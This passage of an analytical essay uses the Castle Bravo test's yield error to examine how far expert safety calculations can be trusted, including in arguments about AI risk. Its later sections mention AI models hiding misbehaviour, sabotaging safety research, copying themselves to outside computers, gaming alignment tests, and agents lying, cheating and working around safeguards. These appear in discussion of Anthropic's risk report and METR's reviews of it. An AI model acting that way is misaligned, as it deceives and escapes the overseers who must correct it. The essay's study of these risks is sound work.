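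Bethe is a link between the two episodes because he was right about nitrogen and later wrong to dismiss lithium-7 as a source of tritium. But his remark about lithium was not the yield forecast.

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) argues that if Los Alamos scientists could make a serious error in the Bravo forecast, nobody should have been very sure of the earlier ignition calculation. He treats the forecast as later work, on which the scientists spent much longer and knew more about fusion, whereas they made the ignition calculation in haste and without outside review. This is a better argument than one that relies on the two calculations sharing an author or date. Ord thinks the chance of a major error in a calculation like the ignition one should be below 1 percent, and doubts that it was.

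But forecasting Bravo's yield was harder than ruling out ignition. The designers had to work out how much fuel would burn in the instant before the bomb blew apart, and a modest error anywhere would change the answer. To rule out ignition, the physicists only had to show that losses exceeded gains, and they could exaggerate every uncertain quantity in the dangerous direction. Bravo's designers could not do this because they needed an accurate estimate. Their failure is therefore weaker evidence against the ignition calculation than Ord suggests.

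### Objections and replies

A commenter on *Book review* asked how an error like Bravo's could matter when, as he remembered it, a wartime study had found a safety margin of about ten million. Bravo's yield was only 2.5 times the forecast. The reply was that the designers had expected almost no energy from lithium-7 and got about as much from it as from lithium-6. On this view, 2.5 understates the mistake because the designers had left out an important process, and a safety margin calculated without such a process doesn't protect against it.

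That reply is good in principle, but it depends on the lithium-7 explanation. If lithium-7 contributed little, the comparison is between Bravo's error, a factor of 2.5, and the margins in the ignition calculation. An error that large in the fusion rate would have cancelled the minimum safety factor of 1.6, but only at a temperature no bomb could produce in enough air, and only if the true rate had been higher than the exaggerated rate used in the calculation. An error of Bravo's size was therefore not enough for a bomb to ignite the atmosphere. Ignition would have required a process missing from the calculation altogether, and Bravo may not be an example of such an omission.

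Bravo alone also does not give an error rate. People remember it because the forecast was wrong, and few remember Ivy Mike or Nectar, whose forecasts were within 6 percent. Ord and colleagues take their rates from elsewhere, citing an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite hospital studies in which staff got 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. These figures show that careful people make mistakes, but they are a poor guide to how often a group of physicists will all miss the same mistake.

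Their evidence from particle physics is more relevant to estimates of catastrophe. One safety study for an earlier collider at Brookhaven, New York, put the risk from one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance that it was flawed, far more than the risk it reported. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a real flaw in the case for its safety. Its defenders had taken the Earth's long survival as evidence that such disasters are rare, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The case supports Ord's view that flaws are common, but also suggests that a flawed argument for safety can have a true conclusion.

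Outsiders can check experts' estimates of nuclear reactor safety against the accident record. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) cites work by John Downer and M. V. Ramana on reactors with claimed failure rates of one per million years of operation. At that rate, the world's 15,000 or so reactor-years should have produced about 0.015 failures, but there have been several serious accidents. Downer and Ramana attribute this to reactors usually failing in ways nobody had anticipated. The reactor record supports Ord's argument more strongly than Bravo does, because the experts had stated a very low probability and the accidents contradicted it.

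Extra uncertainty can raise a reported probability of one in a billion much more than it can lower it, because the probability is already almost zero. For most estimates, it could just as easily lower the risk as raise it. The Castle forecasts missed in both directions, since Koon yielded a ninth of what its designers expected. Ord and his co-authors accept that the argument is symmetrical, so a flaw in the case for a near-certain event should make people less sure of it.

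Critics also worry that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and his co-authors answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. In a discussion on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, one participant applied the same reasoning to the bomb. Perhaps the air could have ignited because nobody detonated a bomb, and without some reason to think this less likely, the mere possibility of error favours neither choice. But there was a reason to think it less likely, because Teller had described a specific way for a bomb to ignite the air, and the explosion would produce heat without precedent on Earth. Nobody had described a way for the air to ignite without a detonation.

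The argument still allows safety to be established. A second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are wrong, and the Oak Ridge measurements provided one for atmospheric ignition. Ord suggests that the Manhattan Project could have appointed one team to attack the case for safety and another to work through the problem separately. Both would have been possible under the secrecy that ruled out ordinary review.

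### Bravo without lithium-7

If Bates and Chadwick are right that lithium-7 played only a minor part, Bravo is still an argument failure, because the forecast was wrong. It may also still be a model error. Bates and Chadwick suggest that the designers misjudged how materials behave under extreme pressure, in which case the model misdescribed something instead of leaving it out. But the fault could also have been in the approximations needed to get an answer from the computers of 1954, which Ord and his co-authors would count as a calculation error. Until someone reconstructs the original forecast, it is safest to classify Bravo as an argument failure of unknown kind.

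The formula still holds, since it applies to any kind of error and does not depend on Bravo. But Bravo is a less useful illustration of it, because the designers never claimed that a 15-megaton explosion was a one in a billion event, and the upper limit they gave the task force was as high as 15 megatons. Bravo shows that a best estimate can be badly wrong, whereas Ord's argument concerns very small probabilities.

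The modern calculations, if correct, also change the practical lesson, which is usually that someone should have asked which reactions the designers had left out. A good critic would have named lithium-7 and found a real mistake. But correcting it might have raised the designers' forecast only a little, and the bomb could still have yielded about twice what they expected.

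## Castle Bravo in arguments about AI risk

Several writers on artificial intelligence use Castle Bravo to argue that a system can surprise the experts who designed it. Their main concern is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, which they fear could escape human control or help create other dangers. The test is good evidence that able people can miscalculate, but much weaker evidence about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Some of these writers' arguments depend more than others on the lithium-7 explanation.

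### What writers use the test to show

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use Castle Bravo to qualify a success story. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in 1942 under the stands of a Chicago stadium. The reactor had almost none of a modern reactor's safety measures. Fermi relied instead on understanding the multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The chain reaction grows if the factor is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Fermi raised the factor to 1.0006 and let the radioactivity double every two minutes for 28 minutes, a roughly 16,000-fold rise, before shutting the reactor down. He knew that raising the factor by about another 0.65 percent would make the reaction grow too fast for anyone to stop.

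Yudkowsky and Soares cite Bravo to show that even Fermi could have been wrong. An effect he had not foreseen, like the effect of lithium-7 in their account of the test, might have left a "Chicago Exclusion Zone". They add that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions, so AI developers have much less reason for confidence than he had.

The physicist Michael Nielsen opened *Which Future?*, a January 2026 talk on superintelligence, with Castle Bravo. He describes the test as a case of outstanding scientists missing a deadly possibility "latent in nature", and compares it to asbestos, leaded petrol and the pesticide DDT, whose inventors also meant well. He argues that superintelligence could uncover such dangers ten or a hundred times faster than people have, while many defences would still depend on institutions that change slowly. He worries most that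 superintelligence will find "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity.

A commenter on an online forum compares Bravo to retraining an AI system with a few small changes and getting a dangerous superintelligence instead of a slightly better model.

All of them give lithium-7 as the cause of the large yield. Bates and Chadwick disputed this explanation in 2024. Nielsen's text and Yudkowsky and Soares's both came later, but neither mentions the dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on the explanation. Fermi's margin was 0.65 percent, so a slightly wrong value for a familiar process could have been as dangerous to him as an unknown process. A mistake about how Bravo's fuel compressed would illustrate that as well as the lithium-7 explanation does.

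Nielsen's argument depends on it more, because he needs an example of a danger that nobody had recognised. Bravo's designers were trying to build a hydrogen bomb, and the extra yield increased a danger they already knew about. The fallout would suit his argument better, because the planners overlooked its main source, a mistake unrelated to lithium-7.

The commenter's comparison of Bravo to a small change with a drastic effect is the weakest, whatever caused the yield. Bravo was the first American test of a new fuel, so it was hardly a small change to a proven design. Its 15 megatons was also the same kind of result as the 10.4 megatons of Ivy Mike two years earlier. Fermi's reactor is a closer match, because a tiny increase in the multiplication factor separates a useful reactor from a runaway one.

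### What AI has in place of a yield forecast

Bravo's designers used a theory of how the bomb worked to calculate its yield, and after the explosion they could compare their prediction with the measured yield. AI developers have no theory or measurement as good as these.

The nearest equivalent is a trend in what AI systems can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. Time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR introduced the measure, according to a note from METR (2026). The note's author, one of the main people behind the original work, warned that many readers overstate how precise the measurements are.

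A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 percent however the analysis was done. The horizons themselves were less certain. People differ in how long they take to complete a task, and a systematic error as large as that difference would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

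The factor of 2.3 is close to Bravo's 2.5, but it is a possible error in measuring models that already exist, whereas Bravo's was an error in a prediction, which measurement exposed on the day of the test. Measuring the models is also becoming more difficult, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on METR's tests of public models.

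Even a precise time horizon would show only how capable a model is, not whether it might act against the people in charge of it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring the latter. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. AI companies therefore cannot calculate how close a model is to causing a catastrophe.

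AI developers have one advantage over Bravo's designers, who could not set off a tenth of the bomb and check the result. Developers can test each model before building the next, which is more like Fermi withdrawing a control rod a foot at a time. They have also had plenty of warning. In *Science and speculation* (2026), Cotra points to thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards.

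Step-by-step testing works only if dangerous abilities and tendencies develop gradually enough for the tests to reveal them. The August 2026 *Risk Report* from the AI company Anthropic lists, among the limitations of its own argument, the possibility that these abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

### Warnings and assurances

Ord's formula mainly affects very low estimates, so it matters far more for assurances of safety than for warnings. In 2020 Ord put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) within a century at about 10 percent. If there is a one in ten chance that his reasoning is unsound, and the risk in that case is anywhere from 5 to 20 percent, the combined estimate is between 9.5 and 11 percent. That difference is too small to change many people's minds.

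If a company had put the risk from a new model at one in a million, the same one-in-ten chance of error would matter far more, because it could account for nearly all the risk. If Bravo makes people less confident in expert reasoning, it should make them doubt a claim of near-certain safety much more than a warning like Ord's.

Anthropic's report contains an assurance of this kind, but expresses the risk in words rather than as a number. The company judged that its models up to 15 July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of ends their developers did not intend. Its previous report had rated the risk very low. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be good at hiding misbehaviour, and that its staff would probably detect and stop harmful attempts. It also listed eight ways in which a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging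 safety research or copying itself to outside computers, and argued separately that this list was sufficient. Bravo is most relevant to that last claim because, on the usual account of the test, the designers' own list of important reactions was incomplete.

In October 2026, METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. They agreed with the conclusion mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

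In the terms of Ord's formula, the reviewers thought that Anthropic's argument could well be unsound, but that a catastrophe was unlikely even if it was. The second judgement depends on what the models can do, so it can't be assessed by comparison with Bravo. It also won't hold indefinitely. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, each more capable model weakens the case, and a company that wants to keep calling the risk low will need better safeguards or better evidence.

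The review provided some, but not all, of the outside criticism that Ord thought the Manhattan Project should have had. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May on a different risk, that an AI model might automate scientific research and so speed up dangerous developments. Anthropic's February report rated this risk very low for its model Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable ones. METR (2026) agreed with the rating but found the evidence inadequate. Some of the evidence came from a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Anthropic had also overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating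 it completely.

The miscounted answer resembles what Ord and his co-authors call a calculation error, and the overlooked possibility resembles a model error. Neither made the conclusion wrong. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the company's evidence.

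By November the margin looked smaller. Anthropic gave METR's reviewers extensive private data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Whether unreliable estimates justify restrictions

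Governments have to decide what to do about AI even if nobody can calculate the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares think ignorance is a reason to stop. They imagine people stacking uranium bricks and not knowing why the bricks grow warmer. One character says not to worry, because scientists cannot agree on how many bricks would be dangerous. The other replies that if leading scientists expect an explosion but cannot say when, this is the wrong time to add bricks.

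Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from the same ignorance but reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability either by pointing to similar past events or by deriving it from a theory. Insurers use past events to estimate the risk of car accidents. Scientists combine both methods for asteroids, extrapolating from the many small impacts they have observed to large ones they have not. Extinction caused by AI has no close precedent and no such theory, so its probability can only be a personal judgement.

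Estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of this happening by 2100, while the median forecaster with a strong record gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

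A forecaster who greatly exaggerates rare dangers can still keep an excellent record, so past accuracy cannot settle disagreements about those dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never reports less than 1 percent. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

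They also answer arguments like Ord's. They accept that a forecaster should allow for the chance that a model is wrong, but point out that no model can supply that chance, or the risk if it is wrong, so anyone who follows the advice has to guess. This is a fair criticism of the numbers people put into Ord's formula. The formula also does little to settle the tournament's disagreement. If the forecasters' 0.38 percent had a 5 percent chance of being unsound, and the experts' 3 percent were right in that case, the combined estimate would be only about 0.5 percent.

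The two sides also disagree about what past accidents can show. Narayanan and Kapoor reject accidents that caused mass deaths as a comparison class for AI catastrophe, because such accidents are not evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, though they allow that past catastrophes can offer qualitative insights. They are right about the comparison class, and one bomb test cannot help anyone choose between 0.38 and 3 percent. But their objection does not apply to Ord, who uses Bravo as an example of expert error and so needs to compare it only with other expert calculations. It applies more to Nielsen, who groups Bravo with asbestos and DDT as a guide to what superintelligence might uncover.

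Bravo also complicates the contrast they draw with asteroids. A hydrogen bomb is a purely physical system, the kind for which they think calculation can work, yet the designers' best estimate of the yield was far too low. This strengthens their case for doubting AI forecasts, which have much less theory behind them, but it is equally a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that AI is safe.

The two sides disagree mainly about who bears the burden of proof. Yudkowsky and Soares place it on those who want to build the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want to restrict it because, they argue, a democratic state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

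The aircraft distances that William Ogle set for Bravo were a precaution of this sort. But keeping aircraft further away sacrificed very little, whereas halting AI development would sacrifice a great deal if the danger turned out to be small. Precautions that sacrifice little may also be insufficient if the danger is large, and one reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked why policies should not have to work in that case too. The same reader objected that their claim that restricting AI would probably increase the risk is also a forecast, of the kind they had just argued is unreliable. The objection is sound, but their argument about political legitimacy does not depend on that claim.

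Cotra is more sympathetic to their standards of evidence than most people who share her fears about AI. She thinks looser scientific standards for policy would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than good AI rules. But she worries that AI is changing too fast for scientific consensus to keep up. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and scientists took about eighty years to reach a consensus. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools appeared to slow programmers down a little. When it tried to repeat the study with tools from later that year, the design no longer worked, because some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their usual tasks without AI.
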